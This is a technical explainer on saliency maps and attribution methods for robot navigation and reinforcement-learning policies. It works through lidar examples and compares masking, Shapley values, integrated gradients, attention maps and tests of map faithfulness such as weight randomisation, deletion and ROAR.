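S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose a robot assigns values of 2, 1 and 0 to going left, straight and right, so it turns left. An engineer masks three objects, one at a time.

| Masked object | New values (left, straight, right) | Blur-style score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal marker | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Arrow pointing left | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Box on the right | 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.36 |

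Masking the goal marker lowers the value of every action equally, so the best action stays the same. SARFA therefore gives the marker a saliency of zero, whereas scoring by the squared change in the values ranks it above the arrow. SARFA is clearly better for explaining why the robot went left.

The treatment of the box is more doubtful. Masking the box and masking the arrow both cut the share of "left" from 67% to 42%, but the box scores lower because masking it also changes how "straight" and "right" compare. Puri and colleagues intend this effect. In one of their chess examples, removing a pawn would make a different move attractive, and they don't count that pawn as a reason for the move played. But obstacles usually influence a robot in the same way as that pawn, by making the alternatives worse. A box on the right is a good reason to turn left, so for navigation an engineer may prefer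 to use Δp alone.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA's maps on forty chess players, who solved 72% of the puzzles with them and 57% without a map. With maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, the players solved only 41%, fewer than with no map. The maps explained the moves of a strong chess program, so highlighting the pieces that mattered to the program also helped people find the right move. A robot that has just hit something may have chosen badly, and a faithful map of its decision might well highlight the wrong objects.

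The SARFA paper also lists limits that apply directly to robots. SARFA removes things, so it cannot show that an empty space mattered. A robot that heads for a gap between two chairs does so partly because the gap is empty. With lidar, an engineer can fill the gap by shortening the readings. Masking can also produce impossible situations, and it treats each item separately, which produced the three zeros for the stopped robot.

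### Random masks for larger models

Masking several items at once avoids that last problem. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They draw 100 random masks, each of which blurs about 30% of the image patches, then run the model with each mask and record the squared change in its action. A patch's score is the average change over the masks that blurred it.

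On the stopped three-beam robot, with open space in place of the blur, this gives each beam a score of 0.09. The robot moves only when all three beams are hidden, and a mask that hides one beam has a 0.3 × 0.3 chance of also hiding the other two.

The averaging can give a score to an input that has no influence. The slowed robot's third beam points at a surface 2 metres away and does not affect the speed, but it still scores 0.033 because some of the masks that hide it also hide the other two beams. A faint patch on such a map therefore need not indicate any influence. The squaring also removes the sign, so the map cannot show whether a patch was speeding the robot up or slowing it down.

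One explanation took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for one decision. Masking patches one at a time would have taken even longer, because three camera views of 16 by 16 patches need 768 runs. Five seconds is too slow for a live display but fast enough for investigating an accident afterward.

Zhang and colleagues experimented with robot arms, not navigation. Across 41 tasks, they compared success with the share of the most influential image area that lay on irrelevant background. The correlation was −0.77, so the model tended to do worse on tasks where the background mattered more. This was the strongest correlation among five cut-offs for "most influential". It does not establish that reliance on the background caused the failures, because the tasks included both familiar and unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliarity could by itself cause both more failures and more scattered maps.

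They warn that the score can mislead when several different actions are reasonable. For example, a robot may be able to pass a pillar equally well on either side. If blurring a bit of wallpaper switches its choice from left to right, the action changes a great deal, so the wallpaper gets a high score even though it only affected the choice between two equally good routes.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a policy, the members are the input elements, and the amount to divide is the difference between the actual output and the output at a baseline. Let N be the set of all n elements, and let v(S) be the output when the elements in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the attribution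 of element i as

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when element i joins the subset. The first is a weight, which makes the sum equal to the average change over all the orders in which the elements could be added.

For the stopped robot, every order starts with all three beams at 3 metres and a speed of 1, and the actual readings then replace the 3-metre values one at a time. Whichever reading goes in first drops the speed to 0, and the other two change nothing. Each beam comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of −1/3. The scores add up to −1, the full change in speed from open space.

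Covert and colleagues point out that calculating Shapley values exactly requires examining all 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, whereas masking one input at a time requires only n evaluations. Three beams have 8 subsets, but a policy with 182 inputs has about 6 × 10⁵⁴, so in practice everyone approximates.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of approximations to Shapley values. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets of the input features and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Deep SHAP works backwards through a neural network layer by layer and is much faster.

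Deep SHAP is fast, but its scores partly reflect how the network organises its arithmetic. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of x₁x₂x₃, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value of each input is 1/3. Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs and then brings in the third, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first, even though the function is the same.

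An engineer also has to decide what should replace the missing elements. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of all zeros can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. In lidar, zero means contact. With a zero baseline, the stopped robot's map is blank again, and every beam in the slowed robot's map gets 0.133, including the one pointing at a surface 2 metres away.

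*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common alternatives to a fixed baseline. Replacement values can be drawn at random from the data, drawn to fit the elements still present, or drawn to follow the causal structure of the data. The second option avoids impossible scenes, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can give credit to inputs the model never uses. Their test model for diabetes ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven still received non-zero scores. If no training example shares any exact value with the input, every element gets the same score. Lidar scans with finely measured distances come close to this case. An engineer can avoid it by counting similar readings as equal, but the scores then depend on how similar the readings have to be.

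### Why correct computations disagree

The table shows the scores for both robots, with every missing beam set to 3 metres. "Adding one beam" is the reverse of masking, because it starts from open space and puts in a single actual reading.

| Method | Stopped robot (0.3, 0.35, 0.4 m) | Slowed robot (0.9, 0.95, 2.0 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one beam | 0, 0, 0 | −0.05, 0, 0 |
| Adding one beam | −1, −1, −1 | −0.6, −0.55, 0 |
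| Shapley values | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −0.325, −0.275, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1, 0, 0 | −0.6, 0, 0 |
| Random masks, 30% hidden | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.110, 0.108, 0.033 |

All of these numbers are correct. Covert and colleagues explain such differences by showing that 26 explanation methods vary only in how they remove inputs, which output they examine, and how they summarise the results. Masking one beam, adding one beam and Shapley values use the same eight speeds here, one for each subset of beams, and differ only in how they summarise them. Integrated gradients follow a straight path from the baseline and use none of the in-between subsets.

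Masking one beam shows whether clearing that beam alone would have let the robot go, and for the stopped robot, none of the three would have. Adding one beam shows whether that reading alone would have been enough to stop the robot, and each of the three would have been. Together, these results show that each beam was sufficient to stop the robot and none was necessary.

An engineer can't tell from the Shapley values how to get the robot moving. A second policy might drop its speed by a third of a metre per second for each beam below half a metre, and a third policy might stop only when all three beams are below it. With the box in place, all three policies keep the robot still and give each beam a value of −1/3, which is a fair division of the slowdown in each case. If one beam were cleared, the robot would stay at rest under the original policy, move at a third of a metre per second under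 the second, and move at full speed under the third.

Mathematical guarantees don't settle which method to use. Lundberg and Lee show that, within a certain class of scores, only one solution has a set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that there are many ways to turn a model into a game, each with its own Shapley values, and that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" in practice. They also prove uniqueness results for both Shapley values with a fixed baseline and integrated gradients. The properties required for the two results differ mainly in one item, and neither version of it has much to do with why a robot stopped. For Shapley values, if the output never falls as an input rises, that input's score must not fall either. For integrated gradients, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to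 the inputs.

### A TurtleBot with 180 lidar readings

In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024), Remman and Lekkas applied these scores to a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. Its policy took 180 lidar readings and the distance and direction of a goal as input, and output a forward speed and a turning rate. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a single walled arena with four columns. They used Deep SHAP because it produced 14.5 explanations per second, compared with 0.44 for Kernel SHAP. They coloured lidar points that raised the chosen command red and those that lowered it blue.

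Near the columns, the colours mostly made sense. In one example, the robot drove between two columns towards its goal. In the turning-rate map, the left column was mainly blue, meaning that it contributed to a right turn, and the right column was mainly red. In another example, the robot had to turn round to reach a goal behind it, and the column straight ahead lowered the forward speed.

The scores for the distant walls were harder to explain. They looked noisy, and at the start of every episode many were large and seemingly random. Scores also jumped sharply from one time step to the next. Remman and Lekkas suggest that the policy had memorised the arena and was using the walls to find its way, since the nearest obstacles should score highest if the policy were only avoiding obstacles. This is plausible for a robot that had only run in one arena, but they present it as a hypothesis and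 did not test it. They could have begun to test it by moving a distant wall or running the robot in a new arena.

The noise could also come from Deep SHAP's approximation. The paper doesn't report a check against more exact values or the reference scans used to compute the scores. The odd pattern repeats at the start of each episode, but this adds little evidence because the robot always started in the middle of the arena and so received nearly the same scan each time.

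To make the display readable, Remman and Lekkas grouped neighbouring lidar points into clusters and coloured each cluster by its average score. The columns became clearly blue or red, and the noise on the walls faded. They acknowledge that clustering could hide some of the complexity of the policy's decisions. Averaging cancels out positive and negative scores within a cluster, and the scores were most mixed on the walls, where the evidence for memorisation was.

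Averaging also understates the importance of large objects. Shapley scores are shares of a total, so the natural way to combine them is to add them. Sixty wall readings with scores of −0.01 each contribute −0.6, and four column readings with scores of −0.05 each contribute −0.2. Averaging makes the column look five times as important as the wall, although its total contribution is only a third as large.

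In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning*, He, Aouf and Song (2021) applied Deep SHAP to a drone that steered using a depth image, its own motion and the goal's position. They built a heat map like Grad-CAM's, but used Shapley values instead of averaged gradients as the weights, and added a short text naming the most influential inputs. Their baseline was a depth image without obstacles.

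In a real flight around a tree, they examined three moments and explained only the steering, because the commanded forward speed at each was the same as at the baseline: 1 metre per second, which was also the drone's speed limit. But equal outputs mean only that the contributions add up to zero, so the tree could have been slowing the drone while something else sped it up by the same amount.

### Why attention weights are not influence

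Most language-guided policies are transformers. These networks cut images and text into pieces called tokens and update each token repeatedly with information from the others. At each update, a token receives a weighted sum

Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j and the aⱼ are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The network computes these weights anyway, so a map of them costs almost nothing. It is tempting to read a large weight as "the robot was looking here".

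Each patch contributes its weight multiplied by vⱼ, but an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose a policy is deciding whether to stop and gives a patch of carpet a weight of 0.9 and a glass door a weight of 0.1. If the carpet's vⱼ has no effect on the score for stopping, and the door's would add 5 at a weight of 1, then the carpet contributes 0 and the door 0.5, even though the carpet is brighter on the map.

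Attention weights must add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when nothing in view matters. After the first few layers, the token at the position of the carpet also contains information from other patches and from the instruction, so a large weight on it may have little to do with carpet.

Zhang and colleagues point out that attention can indicate where a model focuses without establishing that the action depended on that region. They also compared attention with their masking score by altering irrelevant parts of the image and measuring how closely changes in each map followed changes in the action. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for masking and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Attention clearly followed these changes less closely, although masking had a built-in advantage because its scores are calculated from changes in the action.

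"Attention map" can also mean a map taken from a branch added to a policy after training. In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of a trained navigation policy and attached a second branch to its image-processing layers. They trained the branch to choose the same action as the policy and used the branch's internal activity as the map. When the robot turned left, the map tended to highlight the left of the image, and changing the direction of the next waypoint moved the highlight. But the policy doesn't use the branch to choose its actions, and the branch could learn to pick the same actions from different parts of the image than the policy uses.

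### Attention and gradients across past views

A robot that follows written directions poses a further problem, because the evidence for its current action may lie in an image it took several steps ago. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, give the example of a robot told to pass a pool table and then stop at a television. When the robot stops, the television may be visible only in an earlier view, while even older views show the pool table, which no longer matters.

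For each past or current view t, their method scores every pair of an instruction word i and an image patch j:

Mₜ(i, j) = Σ α · max(0, A(i, j) · ∂F/∂A(i, j))

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight from the word to the patch, and F is the raw score of the chosen action. The sum runs over the attention units in layers 8 to 15, and α gives more weight to the units with larger gradients. Multiplying by the gradient fixes the problem with the carpet, whose gradient is zero. Setting negative products to zero has the same drawback as in Grad-CAM, because it removes anything that counted against the action.

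The method then estimates which part of the instruction each view relates to. It adds up the scores for each word and averages the positions of the high-scoring words, where 0 is the start of the instruction and 1 is the end. Past views whose average position is close to that of the current view have more influence on which words count when the method refines the current map. A final filter removes isolated bright patches unless they are strongly linked to a particular word. The average position is a crude measure, since a view linked equally to the first and last words gets the same 0.5 as one linked only to the middle.

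Yao and colleagues found that older methods produce almost the same map throughout a route. With TAM, a 2025 method for explaining the words that vision-language models generate, maps from different stages of the instruction were 96.8% similar on average. The average for their own method was 57.4%.

Part of this gap arises simply because TAM's maps were nearly flat, and any two nearly flat maps are very similar. The brightest 10% of patches held only 13.5% of the total score in TAM's maps, compared with 43.4% in the new maps. The new maps are still an improvement, because flat maps are of little use. But lower similarity does not in itself make a map more faithful. If a policy ignored its progress through the instruction, a faithful map would change less.

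Their test of faithfulness masks the highlighted regions, measures how much the log-probability of the chosen action falls, and subtracts the average fall caused by random masks. They ran it on the policy NaVILA with R2R and RxR, two sets of written routes through simulated buildings. The table gives their results as percentages, where higher is better. DEX-AR is another method for explaining generated text.

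| Method | Faithfulness, R2R | Faithfulness, RxR | Precision, R2R | Precision, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 28.46 | 43.70 | 42.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 27.83 | 35.91 | 28.62 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 23.32 | 7.13 | 6.24 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 21.13 | 9.12 | 7.04 |

On R2R the gain in faithfulness is large. A score of 31.98% means that masking the highlighted regions reduces the action's probability by a factor about 1.4 times that of random masking, compared with about 1.2 times for Grad-CAM. On RxR the lead over Grad-CAM is only 0.63 percentage points, which would give an engineer who already has Grad-CAM installed little reason to switch.

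Tracking the stages accounts for less than half of the advantage on R2R. Without past views or the final filter, the method already scored 26.61%. Adding only the filter raised this to 30.82%, while adding only past views raised it to 27.81%.

Precision improved on both sets, but it measures plausibility, which is how well a map highlights what a person would expect. Yao and colleagues used a language model's text encoder to estimate how closely each type of object in the scene matched the instruction, then measured how much of the highlighted area fell on matching objects. If a robot went wrong because it ignored the stove mentioned in its instructions, a faithful map would not highlight the stove and would score lower on precision. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and precision, so it mixes faithfulness with plausibility.

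Yao and colleagues also use the maps to diagnose three failures. In one, the robot turned left when it should have gone through a doorway on the right before crossing a hallway. The scores had already moved to the later words about the hallway, and the researchers conclude that the robot had skipped ahead. In another, the robot turned towards a stove it was supposed to pass on its way into a dining room. The word "stove" scored higher than "passing by", which they interpret as the robot neglecting the action phrase. In the last, the robot went straight on when it should have turned right into a living room, while the scores stayed on "kitchen" from the previous clause.

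These explanations of what went wrong are specific enough to test easily, but Yao and colleagues did not test them by changing the instructions. If the robot turned left because it had skipped ahead, deleting the later words about the hallway should change the turn. If "passing by" had too little influence, replacing it with "going to" should make little difference. Maps from successful runs would also help, since "stove" may outscore "passing by" in those too.

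## Testing whether a map reflects the policy

Trained policies have no known rule to check a map against, as the three-beam robot did, so researchers check whether the map has properties that a faithful map should have. They scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes, or they remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. Most of these tests come from image classification, and some need adapting for policies that output a speed or steering command.

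### Scrambling the weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

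Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods barely changed as the weights became random, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any network.

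Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient times input by randomising a network's layers, starting from the top. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. An engineer who displays such a map without signs loses the information that best distinguishes a trained network from a random one.

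The lidar equivalent of the edge detector is a program that colours every surface by how close it is. It produces a convincing picture of what an obstacle-avoiding robot responds to, without running the policy. Many participants in de Heuvel and colleagues' study based their guesses on closeness too. The randomisation test would detect such a map, because the map stays the same when the policy's weights change.

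A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. If the order of the scores in a faithful map were reversed, so that the least important reading ranked highest, the map would still change with the weights and still pass. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that plain gradients and SmoothGrad passed both tests on VPT, a control policy that plays Minecraft. That result rules out the worst kind of failure, a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but little else.

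### Unfair failures and easy passes

A method can also fail the test when its maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the standard test images usually contain a single object. A random network still responds to that object, and the trained network should too, so correct maps for the two networks can match.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use features that a random network would not single out. In one task, they combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from the espresso's group. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's maps highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both showed this difference. The evidence consists of example maps, but it undermines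 the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the network.

The same problem occurs with lidar. If a robot sees one box in an otherwise empty hall and an engineer uses open space as the replacement value or baseline, every reading that misses the box already equals that value. Masking one reading at a time, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give those readings a score of zero, so the map can only highlight the box, whatever the policy's weights are. A useful test scene needs several obstacles, including some that should not affect the command.

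Researchers often compare the two maps with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, and treat lower similarity as better. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that unrelated noise scores close to the best possible result on this test. A noisy method, such as plain gradients, therefore looks more sensitive to the weights than a clean one.

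Binder and colleagues also found that randomising layers from the output backwards leaves much of the network working. Features that don't activate the lower layers still have no effect on the output, and features that strongly activate those layers usually still dominate it. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such classifier, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals after a late layer was randomised. A faithful map should therefore have stayed largely the same, but it would have scored worse on the test as a result. This matters less for a small lidar policy with three plain layers than for the transformers used in language-guided robots, which have skip connections throughout.

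The two kinds of test can disagree about which methods are good. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 images and blurred the regions that each method scored highest. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation hurt the classifier much more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, never to rank the methods that pass.

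Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the reward for noise, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. Their "efficient" version makes no direct comparison between maps. It measures how disordered the scores are before and after randomising the whole network:

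q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's scores, which is low when most scores are alike and high when they are spread evenly over many values. A positive q means that the random network's map is more disordered than the original, as expected if the original map described something the network had learned.

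The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat, so every method passed the yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. The rankings also changed a lot. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and in some settings a map of random numbers did not rank last.

Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the three tests by checking whether their results held steady under trivial disturbances and changed under serious ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test averaged 0.61 over 16 combinations of data, network and methods, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The improvement is real but small. The efficient version also has trouble with saturated policies. The stopped robot's gradient map is all zeros, so ξ(e) is zero and the formula divides by zero.

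### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the engineer removes the trained policy's inputs in order of their saliency scores, starting with the highest, and records the output after each removal. If the map is faithful, the output should change early. An insertion test starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order. The area under the resulting curve gives one number per map.

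Both tests use only the order of the scores. For the stopped robot, integrated gradients give the three beams scores of (−1, 0, 0) and Shapley values give each beam −1/3, but a deletion test cannot distinguish the two maps. The robot stays at rest until the engineer has replaced all three readings with open space, so the order of replacement does not affect the result.

When researchers remove a classifier's top-ranked inputs, they usually expect the probability of one class to fall. A speed command can change in either direction, and removing the obstacle that stopped a robot should raise it, so the engineer has to decide in advance which direction to expect. If the test measured only the size of the change, a map would also score well when removing its top-ranked readings made the robot brake harder.

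"Removing" a lidar reading means replacing it with another number. Lidar software also has to fill in a number when a beam returns nothing, and the convention varies. Some software writes the maximum range, which looks like open space to the policy, and some writes zero, which looks like contact. The table shows the slowed robot's speed, in metres per second, with none, one, two and then all three of its readings (0.9, 0.95 and 2 metres) removed.

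| Order of removal | Replaced with 3 m (open space) | Replaced with 0 m (contact) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 0.4, 0.45, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Farthest first | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |

The test correctly gives the better score to the map that ranks the nearest surface highest when removed beams are replaced with open-space readings. If they are replaced with zeros instead, removing any single beam stops the robot, so a good map and its exact reverse get the same score. An engineer who tested only the good map would see the robot stop after one removal and might take this as strong confirmation of the map.

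Open space is the better choice for this question, but it can still create off-distribution inputs. Replacing every second reading on a wall gives the wall a row of narrow slits, which no training room contained. Replacing a run of neighbouring readings with their average produces a curved wall. A real policy may respond to these shapes in ways that reveal little about how it treats an ordinary wall.

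Tests of camera policies involve the same choice. *POKE* (2026), which works with robot policies that take images and instructions, replaces each image token with the average token from the same camera as a stand-in for deleting it. *VLA-Trace* (2026) paints over regions of the image and notes that one style of replacement removes colour and texture but can leave a recognisable silhouette. A policy might still recognise a pedestrian from that silhouette, and the test would then underestimate how much the pedestrian mattered.

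*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the results of patch-removal tests depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them and which class the test measures. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that common tests usually rank methods differently, and cites a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

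### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much off-distribution inputs can distort a deletion test. Replacing a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant colour cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the drop came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the original classifier.

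Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses a saliency method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked ones, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the saliency method has identified informative pixels. To test ROAR, they made an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs had been removed.

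On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Part of this success may come from the test itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR has a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is, as does ROAD, a later test that tries to keep altered images close to normal ones. The two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

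ROAR is poorly suited to investigating one robot's decision, because it evaluates retrained networks rather than the one that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the test can miss an important input if another input carries the same information. For example, the network described earlier braked whenever a dashboard light came on. If an engineer erased the light from every recording and retrained, the new network could learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and its accuracy on recorded data might hardly drop. The light would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original network braked because of it.

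Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because a retrained policy drives differently and encounters different situations, so there is no fixed test set for comparing it with the original. Retraining is still useful for choosing a method before deployment, especially for small lidar policies that train in minutes.

### Subtracting the effect of random masks

A remedy that needs less computation keeps the original policy and subtracts the average effect of removing the same number of inputs at random, as Yao and colleagues did for language-guided robots. If the output changes only because the altered input is unusual, removing highlighted inputs should have the same effect as removing random ones, and the two effects should cancel out.

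On the slowed robot, replacing the two nearest readings with open space raises the speed by 0.6 metres per second. The average change over all three possible pairs is about 0.22, and subtracting it gives the map a score of 0.38. When the readings are replaced with zeros instead, every pair lowers the speed by 0.4, so any map scores zero. The subtraction therefore shows that the test with zeros cannot distinguish good maps from bad ones.

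Comparing the effect of masking the highlighted region with the effect of random masks works only if both disturb the input about equally. A highlighted region is often one solid patch that hides a whole object, whereas random patches are scattered and leave parts of every object visible. The solid patch may then have a larger effect just because it is solid. Moving a mask of the same shape to other parts of the image gives a fairer comparison.

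### Five masking methods on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran both weight randomisation and insertion tests on policies that choose actions. They trained one policy for each of four Atari games (Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders). For 1,000 situations per game, they made maps with five methods: simple patch masking, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring, SARFA, random masks, and LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results.

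Each insertion test started from a fully hidden frame and revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. Huber and colleagues hid pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. They measured the value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how well the game is going, and its advantage, which is that value minus the average value of all the actions. The advantage relates more closely to why the policy chose the action. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how masking methods make their maps.

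The table gives the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better. Simple patches and SARFA used black to make these maps, and the LIME column shows results for one of three ways of dividing the image.

| Output and filling in the test | Patches | Blurring | SARFA | Random masks | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
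| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

SARFA's maps, which were made using black, were the best guide to the chosen action when the test also used black, but the worst when it used noise, scoring below a random map. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with blurring instead, the score under noise rose to 1.12 and the score under black fell from 1.70 to 0.23. The scores for simple patches changed in the same way when grey replaced black.

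In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored slightly higher than every method in the main comparison when the test measured the advantage under noise (0.40 against 0.38, and 0.89 against 0.87). The margins are so small that they suggest the methods were no better than random there. This is a poor result, because the researchers had chosen the methods' settings from 4,918 combinations by their performance on insertion tests.

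In the weight randomisation test, most of the methods clearly depended on what the network had learned. The exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blurring, whose maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns features into a choice of action. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes over all actions, largely fixed the problem. This measurement supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the blur score.

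These results apply to robots more directly than results from photographs do, because the networks choose actions. A map made with black patches ranks inputs by the effect of blacking them out, which may differ from the effect of replacing them with noise. An engineer who wants to know whether an obstacle mattered should therefore replace it with input that resembles the scene without it. The choice of output to explain also matters. In a 2021 version of the benchmark, most methods regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which helps to predict future reward, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did.

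### Tests on robots that act

These tests are harder to run on robots because some policies generate each action from random noise, so the same image can lead to different actions, and because every action changes what the robot sees next. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) describes one of the most carefully controlled recent tests, for policies that turn images and instructions into movements. It starts the normal and masked runs from the same noise, so the noise cannot cause a difference between them, and it uses random regions as a control. It masks image patches inside the network's vision encoder, before the network adds information about their position.

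The test measures the mask's effect in two ways. In the first, the robot follows its normal actions throughout. At each new observation, the program also runs the policy on a masked copy and records how far the two action sequences differ. This isolates the mask's effect at that moment, but a large numerical difference may have no practical consequence. In the second, a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the actions from the masked image for 15 steps, then takes a new image, and the program masks the newly highlighted region. This can show whether losing the region changes the outcome of the task. But after the first 15 steps, the masked robot is in a different place from the normal one, so a later collision can't be traced to the mask at any single moment.

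*VLA-Trace* masks named regions, which are the target object, the robot's gripper or body, and the background, to check whether the regions that attention highlights are needed for the action. It leaves the weights and the instruction unchanged. A navigation version might mask the doorway, the floor or a pedestrian. Named regions make the result easier to interpret, but the test can miss a dependence on something nobody thought to list, such as a reflection on the floor.

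Recent work on driving has concentrated on written explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) had people assess the written reasoning of a leading driving model and found no clear link between the quality of the reasoning and how well the model drove. The study then trained for consistency between reasoning and behaviour, which it calls necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Its driving tests were open-loop, meaning the planned path never affected what the model saw next, so they could not capture how small errors build up.

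### Maps that change when the behaviour does not

Some maps depend on details that make no difference to the policy. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data without affecting the model, and found that many methods then gave misleading attributions. They argue that a map should respond to such a change only if the model does.

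Lidar software routinely shifts readings by a constant. Suppose a programmer subtracts 1.5 metres from every reading to centre the data around zero, and adjusts the three-beam rule so that the robot behaves exactly as before. The slowed robot's nearest reading changes from 0.9 to −0.6. Its plain gradient is still 1, but gradient times input changes sign, from 0.9 to −0.6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also change sign, from 0.4 to −0.6, because zero used to mean contact and now means a surface at 1.5 metres. Integrated gradients stay the same if the engineer chooses the baseline as a physical distance, such as 3 metres, and converts it in the same way as the readings.

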